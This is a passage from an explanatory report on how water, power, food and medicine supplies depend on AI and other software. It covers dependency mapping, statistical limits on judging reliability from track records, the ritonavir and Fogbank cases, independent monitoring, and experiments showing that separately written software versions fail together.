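The bank then sets its limits on disruption, checks that each fallback has staff who still know how to run it, and adds up its exposure to each provider. In one of Shelby's examples, a customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 as long as the bank keeps a contact centre that can take the calls. If managers shrink the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though the software hasn't changed. A model that monitors payments is in Tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the fixed rules it replaced. One AI company may supply several minor tools, and losing them all at once could matter a great deal.

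A system's tier can depend heavily on people. The controller at the invented waterworks is in Tier 2 if operators can dose by hand within 12 hours, but in Tier 1 if they need 48 hours and the town can't ration water in time.

Shelby usefully adds that a limit should cover wrong answers as well as outages. He describes a lending model that scores every application on time but grows less accurate for a new group of customers. That decline would never breach a limit on hours of outage. The waterworks likewise needs two limits. It might tolerate six hours below the minimum supply, but no under-disinfected water leaving the tanks.

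Several things change when the method is applied to water instead of banks. A bank can often reverse a wrong payment and compensate the customer, but nobody can recall water that people have drunk, so the limit on quality has to take effect before delivery. Storage helps because staff can test water while it sits in the tank.

Substitution is also slower for a water supply than for a bank. Shelby recommends software that lets a bank swap one AI provider for another without rebuilding everything around it. A new dosing controller has to fit the existing pumps and valves and work with this particular river's water, and software can't replace a missing valve. A supply slightly below the minimum may also be unsafe, because dirty groundwater can enter through leaks when a water network loses pressure.

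Shelby's register also covers only AI, so a waterworks that copied it exactly would leave out chlorine, electricity and any treatment step that a retired engineer never explained. A failure in any of these could stop the water supply just as an AI failure could.

### Five services that each work 99.9% of the time

Suppose the invented waterworks needs five services at once: the controller, its licence server, the river sensors, a data link and the laboratory's reporting system. Each is available 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are working at a given moment is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. At least one of them is therefore down for roughly 44 hours a year.

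For any number of independent services that are all necessary, with availabilities a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, the general formula is:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

At least one is unavailable for 8,760 × (1 − A) hours per year. If a supplier measured its 99.9% from the customer's end, that figure already includes failures further up the chain, so the mapper shouldn't multiply those in again.

Taps can keep running while a service is down if the tanks are full, so 44 separate one-hour gaps would do little harm, but one 44-hour gap could be an emergency. A service that fails once in ten years, for 88 hours, also has an availability of 99.9%, so it's worth asking every supplier for its longest outage as well as its average availability.

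Now suppose that, without the operator knowing, all five services run on the same company's cloud, which causes half of each one's downtime. The time when at least one service is down falls from 44 hours a year to about 26, because many of the outages now overlap. But all five are down together for more than four hours a year. If they failed independently, the chance of that at any given moment would be one in a thousand million million. An operator can cover for a missing sensor by taking samples, or for a broken data link by using the phone, but it is much harder to cover for everything at once.

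When services share a hidden supplier, the formula overestimates total downtime and greatly underestimates the risk of losing several services at once. The same error makes backups look much safer than they are. Two independent data links, each working 99.9% of the time, would both be down for about 32 seconds a year, but if they share that cloud company in the same way, the figure is more than four hours.

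### Loops that matter when everything is off

AI runs in data centres, which need electricity, telecommunications and usually water for cooling. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) counts energy and water use among AI's direct environmental impacts. Use of both is growing quickly. Goldman Sachs forecasts that US data centres will need 66 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 31 in 2025 (Utility Dive, *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, 2026).

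Meanwhile, grid operators are starting to use AI. According to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, several of the 278 projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 aim to help operate the grid. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a national laboratory's work with Amazon on tools to help grid operators through hurricanes, wildfires and attacks. The laboratory will test the tools in a hybrid cloud, which combines local machines with Amazon's. If operators came to depend on Amazon's machines, they might lose access to them during the emergencies the tools are meant for.

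A loop like this does little harm while everything is running, but it matters after a blackout, when something has to start first. Grid operators restore power in stages, beginning with a few power stations that can start without outside electricity, such as hydroelectric dams or plants with diesel generators. They connect these to other stations and then to small blocks of customers, keeping supply and demand balanced at every stage. They need working communications throughout. If they also need an AI tool in a data centre whose generators have run out of fuel, they can't restore the grid until the data centre has power, and the data centre depends on the grid for that power.

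In October 2021, a maintenance error disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The outage also broke many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

An analyst can look for such loops by imagining that everything on the map is off. The analyst crosses out each item that can start with nothing else running, then each item that needs only what is already crossed out, and repeats this until nothing more can be crossed out. Anything left is in a loop or depends on something that is. In the invented waterworks, the pumps need grid power, the power station needs cooling water from the waterworks, and the controller needs a remote server that needs both power and water. A diesel generator and an operator who can dose by hand would break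 the loop, but only until the fuel runs out, so the map should also show how long the fuel lasts.

### How much AI runs essential supplies in 2026

Here, an AI system is advisory if a person has to act on its output, and it has direct control if it can open a valve or switch a circuit by itself. As of late 2026, most documented uses in essential supplies are advisory. But documentation is limited, and regulators are still trying to find out what utilities have installed.

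Electricity seems to be the essential good furthest along in using black-box systems. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes AI agents that California's grid operator uses every night to review more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service. The agents finish in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro works for the company that built the system, which is a reason to treat his praise with some caution, but the operator does use it daily.

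The tools from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, work similarly. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents an assistant that answers control-room questions about alarms and offers "basic suggested actions". The research firm Verdantix says in *Market Insight* that AI use is spreading in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

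Some infrastructure operators appear to be giving AI more direct control. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI to isolate faults. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that early adopters are putting AI into the control loop of physical processes, and that companies are exploring AI agents for solar, wind and battery farms. Lee sells protection against such risks and doesn't count the adopters, so his account is better evidence that this use is growing than of how common it is.

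A system that only gives advice can also matter nearly as much as one that has control. Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, plans to base its demand forecasts partly on a Google weather model. Its finance chief said that an error of one degree can change demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power, Utility Dive reported. If staff stop making their own forecasts, they will have little basis for overruling Google's. The utility also plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step processes by themselves, but declined to say which.

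One company's AI can cause problems for another company that has none. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid and found that overall performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI. Operators without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected actions. Although this evidence comes from simulations, it is a good reason to include neighbours' systems when mapping what an essential good depends on.

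Surveys provide little of this information. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 78% of US utility innovation leaders said they were deploying at least one AI application to manage interconnection demand. That mostly concerns new customers who want to connect, such as data centres, so the figure is weak evidence of who or what runs the grid from minute to minute.

In September 2026, New York's regulator ordered gas, water and electric utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI because, as Utility Dive reports, the real extent of its use "remains unclear". The utilities had 60 days to file their first reports and must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general asked for a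 similar review in October.

Water companies use much less AI. In the survey of large US utilities, which predates ChatGPT, 12 of 49 had used some form of AI and none had fully integrated it. Only 13% of invited utilities gave valid answers. More recently, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) reported from a survey of 100 professionals that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. Xylem (2026), which sells water technology, cites a count of 107 AI initiatives led by utilities in 2025, but that doesn't measure what share of water depends on them.

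Nearly all water utilities in North America have automated control systems, but these follow rules that an engineer wrote and can usually read. The hypothetical waterworks, where a learned controller sets the doses directly, is therefore ahead of normal practice.

The evidence on food is weaker still. In *AI Is Destroying Grocery Supply Chains*, Wilkins cites a study that found AI in all six stages of the UK food system, from farm supplies to waste, but this could mean that a few firms at each stage use it or that nearly all do. He also relays a researcher's warning that companies often no longer ask managers to override automatic shipments, which would be close to direct control. But his examples of empty shelves and closed meat plants come from cyberattacks, so they show that food companies depend on computers but are weak evidence that they depend on AI.

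On farms, AI mostly gives advice. In her essay *Farming in the Dark*, the campaigner Vogliano complains that farmers can't see how the tools reach their recommendations, and that large seed and pesticide companies such as Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva are behind many of them. She gives no figures, but if thousands of farms took the same bad advice in the same season, the effect could resemble that of a crop disease.

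Medicines have no comparable public count. Drug factories have to validate their processes and document changes, which probably slows their adoption of black-box systems. Draft EU manufacturing guidance from July 2025 would exclude generative AI and models that keep learning during use from critical production steps. For now, dependence on a shared factory may be a bigger danger than dependence on a shared algorithm. In 2024 a hurricane flooded a North Carolina plant that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in US hospitals.

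### What a map leaves out

Undeclared tools are the easiest to miss. Shelby notes that AI often comes inside a purchased product, or a small team adds it to its own work without telling whoever keeps the register. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* examines how vendors are building AI into the control and management systems that grid operators buy. Some utilities in the water survey may also have answered "no" when their equipment already used AI.

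New York's broad definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals that people set. It should cover most learned controllers, but it could still miss an ordinary valve-control program that an AI wrote and nobody read, because the finished program need not contain any AI.

Declared tools may also be hard to trace. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A utility that keeps no such record may know that it owns a tool but not which decisions depend on it.

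Suppliers' suppliers are harder to find, because a supplier can truthfully say that its controller has never failed without mentioning whose model or data centre it uses. Lee suggests asking what would happen if an AI vendor disappeared overnight after a market crash. The waterworks should also ask whether anyone will tell it when the model changes. Shelby warns that a provider may replace a model without notice, in which case the tests a customer ran last year were of a different model.

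Some components are so common that people don't think to list them. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to record their activity. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within days, while many organisations were still trying to find out which of their programs contained Log4j. Few people would think to list PHP either, although most of the world's websites use this programming language.

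A waterworks with no PHP in its control room might still depend on it to order disinfectant, if the chemical supplier's website uses it. If a flaw in PHP forced the supplier to close the site for repairs, a waterworks with ten days of stock would only be inconvenienced. But if the supplier of the dosing controller used PHP for the page where operators approve new dose settings, the same flaw could matter within hours. A software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program, would let staff check each program for PHP in minutes instead of ringing every supplier.

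Cryptography is a deeper shared component, since competing companies' products often use the same mathematics to protect remote connections and to prove that an update is genuine. In 2017 researchers found that one chip maker's software had been producing weak keys for years, and Estonia had to suspend the digital functions of hundreds of thousands of identity cards until their holders updated them. A bigger change is now under way because quantum computers may one day break some of the cryptography in common use. In 2024 the United States published its first main post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist such attacks. A waterworks can prepare by listing where it uses cryptography and which devices can't accept a replacement. The list of devices may be long, because pumps and their control boxes often stay in service for decades.

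Two people can roughly estimate how many dependences they have missed by making separate maps without talking to each other. If one finds 30 dependences, the other finds 24, and 20 appear on both maps, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 20, or 36. Together they have found 34, so perhaps two are missing. If only 12 appear on both, the estimated total rises to 60 and the number missing to 18. The method assumes that the two people overlook different things. Both may well overlook PHP, so the true total is probably higher.

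## Judging reliability when only behaviour can be seen

A map can show that the invented waterworks depends on its learned controller, but not how likely the controller is to fail. If nobody can understand the controller by looking inside it, most of the evidence has to come from its record. Five years without a serious failure would be only limited reassurance, because a controller that has one every 20 months on average could, with some luck, have the same record.

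### The rule of three

Treat each day, batch or decision as a trial, and suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set the chance of such a run at 5%:

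(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. After 100 such trials, for example, the bound is 3%. The rule also works for stretches of time. Five years without a failure give a bound of 3/5, or 0.6 failures a year, about one every 20 months.

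The bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n. Nor is it an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower. If the record includes one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. A supplier who quotes only the failure-free run since the last failure therefore makes the record look better than it is.

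Suppose the managers of the waterworks want to show that the controller fails seriously at most once in 100 years. For 3/n to be no more than 0.01 a year, n must be at least 300 plant-years without a serious failure. One plant would take 300 years to reach that total. Twenty plants with the same controller could reach it in 15 years, if the plants are alike and fail independently.

Both conditions are hard to meet. If 15 of the 20 plants draw their water from lakes, which change slowly, the controller has been tested on river water at only five. Those five together provide 75 plant-years of data, so the bound for rivers is one failure in 25 years.

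The assumption that the plants fail independently matters even more. A bad update could stop all 20 controllers on the same day, so for that danger the 20 plants provide 15 years of evidence, not 300. The upper bound on the rate of such failures is then one every five years. Pooling therefore helps least in judging the failure that would be hardest for the country to cope with.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

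Some systems have to be far more reliable than a waterworks controller. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at the required failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has several systems that could fail this badly, so the requirement isn't absurd.

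Testing many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the test enough when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure if they test one copy, and 114 years if they test 10,000.

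Finding and fixing faults is worthwhile, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, at its 40th failure during debugging, had run for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it had run for 70 times the estimate at that point. Engineers fix the most frequent faults early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except another long run without failure.

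A slow system is more practical to test, because a computer can run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year test shrinks to about 16 months if the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. If the invented controller sets a dose every 15 minutes, it makes about 10.5 million decisions in 300 years, which a computer could test in 12 days at the same speed.

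300 years of river records are hard to find. If the waterworks has ten years of records, replaying them 30 times adds no new floods. A simulator can generate new floods, but the results then depend on how accurately it models the river. Someone also has to decide whether each dose was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than running the test.

One option is to design the system so that it doesn't depend on a single piece of software having a tiny failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from separate protection. Showing even that failure rate takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

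### What other evidence can add

People rarely judge a system on its record alone. They may know that its makers are competent, that an earlier version worked or that the design is simple. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to work out how much such knowledge is worth. For someone who starts out knowing nothing, the chance that a system with t₀ clean years will survive another t years is:

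t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After five years without a failure, the hypothetical controller has a 5/6 chance (83%) of running without one for the next year and an even chance of doing so for the next five. In a simple version of their model, good prior evidence counts as extra years without a failure. If the managers judge that what they know about the supplier is worth 20 such years, the chance for the next year rises to 25/26 (96%). That is a useful gain, but the figure of 20 is a judgement that someone should have to justify.

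At very high levels of reliability, confidence in a system depends almost entirely on judgement. An engineer who tests a system for a thousand hours and concludes that its typical time to failure is a million hours must more or less have believed that before the test began.

A supplier's past successes are only limited evidence that its next system will be good. If a development method has produced nine good systems out of nine, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, there is still a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) that the tenth won't be good. Even this estimate assumes that the tenth project resembles the others, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

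When engineers make small changes to a trusted design, more of its track record still applies than if they replaced it with a new one. This argument is weaker for a neural network, because retraining can alter every weight and the engineers can't tell which behaviours have changed. If the supplier sends a retrained network every month, twenty plants together run each version for less than two plant-years, and the bound is nearly two serious failures per plant per year. A mathematical proof can cover cases that no test has reached, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something about the real river.

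Excellent software does exist. Airliner software has a good safety record, although certifiers rely on good practice because they can't confirm the reliability figures. Littlewood and Strigini claim that people can't know beforehand that a system is this reliable, and that they find out, if at all, only after a great deal of use.

### A record belongs to the conditions that produced it

The rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. An engineer who knows that a bridge held 40 tonnes can be fairly sure that it will hold 30, but software is less predictable. Water-treatment software may work correctly when the water is very muddy or very cold and still fail when it is both. People can learn almost nothing about how the software handles that combination from a long record that doesn't include it.

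Changes inside the system can also make its past record a poor guide to its reliability. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a fault in a recent software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, equal to 180 years of allowed downtime. A learned controller's record can stop applying just as suddenly, for example if the waterworks buys a different coagulant or moves a sensor.

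### How a medicine changed after 240 good batches

In March 1996, US regulators approved ritonavir, an HIV drug that Abbott Laboratories sold as Norvir. Abbott's chemists had looked for different crystal forms of the drug but found only one. Steve Lichter, an Abbott manufacturing director, said the company had made about 240 batches of capsules, all of which passed a test of how well the capsules dissolved (Lichter (1998), in *Norvir Advisory*).

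By the rule of three, 240 clean batches give an upper bound of 3/240, or 1.25%, on the failure rate per batch. In late May and early June 1998, ten batches in a row failed. If batches failed independently at that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in ten billion billion. The bound applied only to the conditions under which the 240 batches were made, and those conditions had changed. Lichter said there was "no early warning", and the earlier results had shown no gradual decline.

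Microscopy showed fine needles in the failed batches instead of the usual rods. The molecules were the same but had packed together differently, and the new form was much less soluble. *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs on the Late Stages* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000) reports that only about a fifth as much of it dissolved in cold mixtures of alcohol and water. The capsules held a solution with almost as much of the old form as the liquid could dissolve. That was far more than the liquid could hold of the new form, so the drug crystallised.

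The new crystals then spread, because a trace of them could make more of the drug crystallise the same way. Abbott moved to a second production line and soon found them there. It refitted that line with new tanks, pipes and air filters, but the first batch still contained the new crystals. Its laboratories became contaminated, and then the crystals appeared at its plant in Italy, shortly after a visit by scientists who had been exposed to them. Chemburkar and colleagues leave open whether the timing was a coincidence, but Lichter found it inconceivable that the outbreaks were independent. It would have been a serious mistake to treat the plants as separate backups.

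Chemists checked the drug's purity and acidity, among other things, and found no link to the failures. They found that a washing step had changed, but at least 12 good batches had been made after the change. Bauer, Spanton and colleagues (2001), in *Ritonavir*, later concluded that the new crystal form appeared when a very concentrated solution also contained a breakdown product of the drug, which probably gave the crystals something to grow on.

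About 70,000 people were taking ritonavir, mostly as capsules. Abbott switched the capsule users to a liquid version it already made. In a July 1998 letter to doctors, Abbott Laboratories (1998) suggested chocolate milk to improve the taste and said capsules already in circulation were safe and effective. Before the crisis, the company had applied for approval of a new soft capsule, which it then adapted to work with either crystal form. US regulators approved the new capsule on 29 June 1999 (*Drug Approvals for June 1999*, 1999), and Abbott Laboratories (1999) promised that American pharmacies would have it the following week.

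Abbott took about a year to bring capsules back, but much less time to arrange a liquid substitute. The company said the liquid let patients continue treatment, but according to a later study by Merck researchers, the crisis left patients untreated. The original form was not lost for good, as some retellings suggest. Abbott's chemists learned to make it again by keeping the new crystals out of the reactor and adding crystals of the old form at the right moment.

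Other medicines may have the same weakness. Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* cites an estimate that 15% to 45% of marketed small-molecule drugs could have a more stable crystal form that nobody has found. Many of those forms may never appear or may do no harm, but a manufacturer can't tell from a long run of good batches which drugs are at risk.

### The impurity that nobody had tracked

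Something unwanted got into a working process in the ritonavir case. Engineers making Fogbank, a classified material in the US Navy's W76 nuclear warhead, instead removed something their process needed.

The US made Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, in the 1980s, and needed more when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The original plant was gone, and only a small pilot plant remained. The agency had identified Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks and had a plan for it, but didn't carry out the plan effectively. The first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008, and the agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

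Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, in 2009. Its explanation, as summarized in NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, was an impurity in the original material that turned out to be essential. According to a popular retelling by Historic Mysteries, modern cleaning methods were removing the substance that produced this impurity. Once the engineers knew this, they could deliberately add the right amount and control the quality better than the original makers had.

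The agency said, in a reply that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, that such difficulties are normal when starting to make a complex material. That's partly fair, because even good records might not have mentioned an impurity nobody was tracking. But experienced staff and the old equipment could have helped people notice what had changed. To preserve a working process, a drug or chemical plant should probably keep samples of its old ingredients and products as well as the written recipe, so that chemists can compare them with a new batch that fails.

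### Finding failures that raise no alarm

Abbott caught the bad capsules by testing whether they dissolved, which it could do without knowing why they might not. Without that test, the factory would have unknowingly kept making bad capsules that looked fine.

Silent failures also make a record look better than it is. If people notice only half of the serious failures, the bound after n apparently clean trials is 6/n instead of 3/n. If they notice only one in ten, the bound is 30/n, so 300 apparently clean plant-years can't rule out a failure every ten years.

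In November 2025, for example, Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors in the United States might show blood sugar as lower than it was. The company traced the fault to one production line and had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide possibly linked to it. The sensors kept sending readings, and a person with diabetes who trusts a false low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin. A finger-prick test can reveal the error because it measures glucose in blood with a separate device.

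The invented waterworks needs an independent measurement for the same reason. Suppose its chlorine sensor starts reading too high. The controller adds less chlorine until the reading is back on target, so the control-room screen looks normal while the water gets too little chlorine. A second program that reads the same sensor would miss the error, but an operator could detect it with a hand-held test kit or from the scales under the chlorine tank. At two grams per cubic metre, 100,000 cubic metres of water should use 200 kilograms of chlorine a day. If only 150 kilograms have gone, the average dose was 1.5 grams per cubic metre.

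Checking the inputs can catch problems before they affect the dose. A simple program can flag a reading that is physically impossible, jumps too fast or stays exactly the same for hours (real rivers fluctuate). It can also warn staff when the river is muddier or colder than anything in the controller's training records. The controller may still be right in those conditions, but its past performance is no longer much evidence of that, so it's a good time to take extra samples.

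Staff can also compare the controller's coagulant dose with that of a simple model, such as a formula based on the muddiness of the water. The two will often differ, since the waterworks presumably bought the controller because it does better than the formula, so an alarm should sound only when the difference exceeds a set threshold. With a comparison every 15 minutes, a 1% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm a day, and operators soon learn to ignore it. Requiring three disagreements in a row would cut false alarms a lot, but it would also delay any reaction by another half an hour and use up some of the time the tanks provide. A slow drift may stay below any threshold for weeks, so someone should check the average difference too.

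Test cases with known answers are good at catching changes in the software. Every week, and after every update, engineers can run a copy of the controller on data from 50 difficult past days for which they know a good dose. They shouldn't give these cases to the supplier, who might train the next version on them. These tests won't reveal a bad sensor, but having the sensor measure a bottle of water with a known amount of chlorine will.

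Testing a system on known cases can still miss a real fault. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs worsened some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. At its peak, one bug affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting. Complaints are also a kind of independent measurement, and a water company should check whether calls about taste or smell come from the same part of town. But it can't rely on complaints to detect failed disinfection, because people can't taste most germs.

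### What understanding adds, and when a record is enough

Understanding a system can reveal a danger that has never occurred. In *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025) used modern computer models to calculate how ritonavir molecules could pack together. In their calculations, the new form was the most stable at room temperature and roughly half as soluble as the old one. Anyone who also knew that the capsules were nearly saturated would have seen that they couldn't tolerate such a drop in solubility. The study puts the cost of the crisis at $250 million and argues that the calculation would probably have led Abbott to choose a safer formulation if it had been possible in the 1990s.

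The Merck researchers already knew the outcome, which makes any prediction look easier. Their method also couldn't have predicted when the new form would appear, and it didn't cover arrangements as complicated as a third form that chemists found later. So they still recommend laboratory searches even when the model finds no threat. Still, the model provided information about the new form that the 240 good batches couldn't, because that crystal had never formed in any of them.

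Understanding how a process works also helps people decide how much of its track record still applies after a change. A chemist who knows what a washing step removes can judge whether a replacement step is equivalent. Without that knowledge, the safe assumption is that the track record applies only to the original process.

A track record can be enough by itself to judge reliability when the required failure rate is modest, conditions are stable and people would notice a failure quickly. Many medicines meet these criteria reasonably well because manufacturers make thousands of similar batches and test each one. The program that forecasts next week's demand at the waterworks meets them too, because staff see every forecast error within days and a bad forecast does little harm.

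Even for the dosing controller, a record of past behaviour may be enough to judge one risk, that it simply stops. If operators can take over within 12 hours and the tanks hold 18 hours' supply, a stop leads only to some overtime. The managers might accept one stop a year, and three plant-years without a stop would be enough to support that rate. An unnoticed week of under-disinfected water every year would be unacceptable, and no record they could gather in a working lifetime would rule out that danger well enough. They need to guard against it with a chlorine alarm that has its own sensor and that the controller can neither read nor switch off.

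## Adding backup systems that do not fail together

A separate chlorine alarm can warn the operators of the invented waterworks that a dose is wrong, but something still has to set the right one. The usual answer is redundancy, having more than one way to perform a function so that one failure does not stop it. Suppose the waterworks buys a second controller, and each of the two sets a bad dose once in 1,000 decisions. Multiplying the rates gives the correct chance that both are wrong at once, one in a million, only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one controller makes a failure of the other no more likely.

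Two pumps often fail almost independently, because pumps mostly fail by wearing out and two rarely wear out in the same hour. Software fails in situations that its design handles badly. Two controllers on the same river are exposed to the same situations at the same time, so identical copies fail together. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers ran the same software. Both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because a number was too large for the space the programmers had allowed, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

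### Why separate teams are not enough

Engineers hoped to keep programs from failing together through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and a vote among the outputs decides the result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs from separate teams can still fail together.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a job. For each situation x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that get it wrong, so θ is near zero for easy situations and higher for hard ones. If a buyer picks one program at random, its chance of failing in use is the average of θ over all situations, counting common situations more heavily:

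P(one fails) = E[θ]

Now the buyer picks a second program, separately from the first. In a given situation x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over situations gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between situations, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

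Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives the squared average but leaves out the variance, which is zero if every situation is equally hard and positive otherwise. If some situations are harder than others, two programs will on average fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their programmers never met.

Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, and that each version fails in 10% of hard situations and never in the rest. Each version then fails in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or once in 1,000. Both fail in 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000. The square of the average failure rate accounts for only 0.000001 of that, and the variance accounts for the other 0.000099. When the first version fails, the situation must be hard, so the second version has a 10% chance of failing too.

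If the waterworks makes a dosing decision every 15 minutes, both controllers will be wrong together about every 104 days on average. Multiplication would have predicted once in 28 years. (Real failures would come in bunches, since a flood lasts for days.)

If a fraction θ of programs fail in a given situation, a majority vote among three versions fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, voting cuts failures from 1,000 per million cases to 280. If the versions failed independently, it would cut them to about three. Voting can also increase failures when more than half of programs get a situation wrong. If 60% do, a vote among three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions pushes that towards 100%.

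*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a more hopeful version of the theory, by Littlewood and Miller, which allows for two development methods whose programs tend to fail in different situations. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If one controller tends to fail when the water is muddy and the other when it is cold, they may fail together less often than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. So making a backup work differently matters more than having somebody else write it.

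### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The formula does not specify how much difficulty varies in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. They estimated that the million tests represented about 20 years of use.

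Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

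Voting still helped. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the programmers were students working without a proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow different designs. They also claimed that their own experiments produced different results.

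In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had also used students and had never tested whether programs failed independently. The 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing, and each program got a different set so that the check would not filter out shared faults. On program quality, they replied that the programs in one of the critics' experiments had failed 27% of the time, though perhaps on deliberately hard cases. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults that coincided with those of a student with none. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that they failed independently.

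One critic argued that a vote goes wrong only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. They were right about aircraft, but a waterworks with 18 hours of stored water can go briefly without an answer.

Bishop objects more convincingly that the missile task may have been close to a worst case. It combined many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition showed only when all the others were false. Those moments came at the same time for every program, which would make even unrelated errors show up together. But the NASA programs left little room for this effect, and voting among three of them cut the average failure rate only fourfold. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter development rules and more testing, voting cut failures about 13-fold. So the critics had a point that better methods help, but the evidence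 against assuming independence is strong.

Knight and Leveson said only that nobody should rely on N-version programming for extreme reliability, not that engineers should avoid it.

### The same experiment with coding agents

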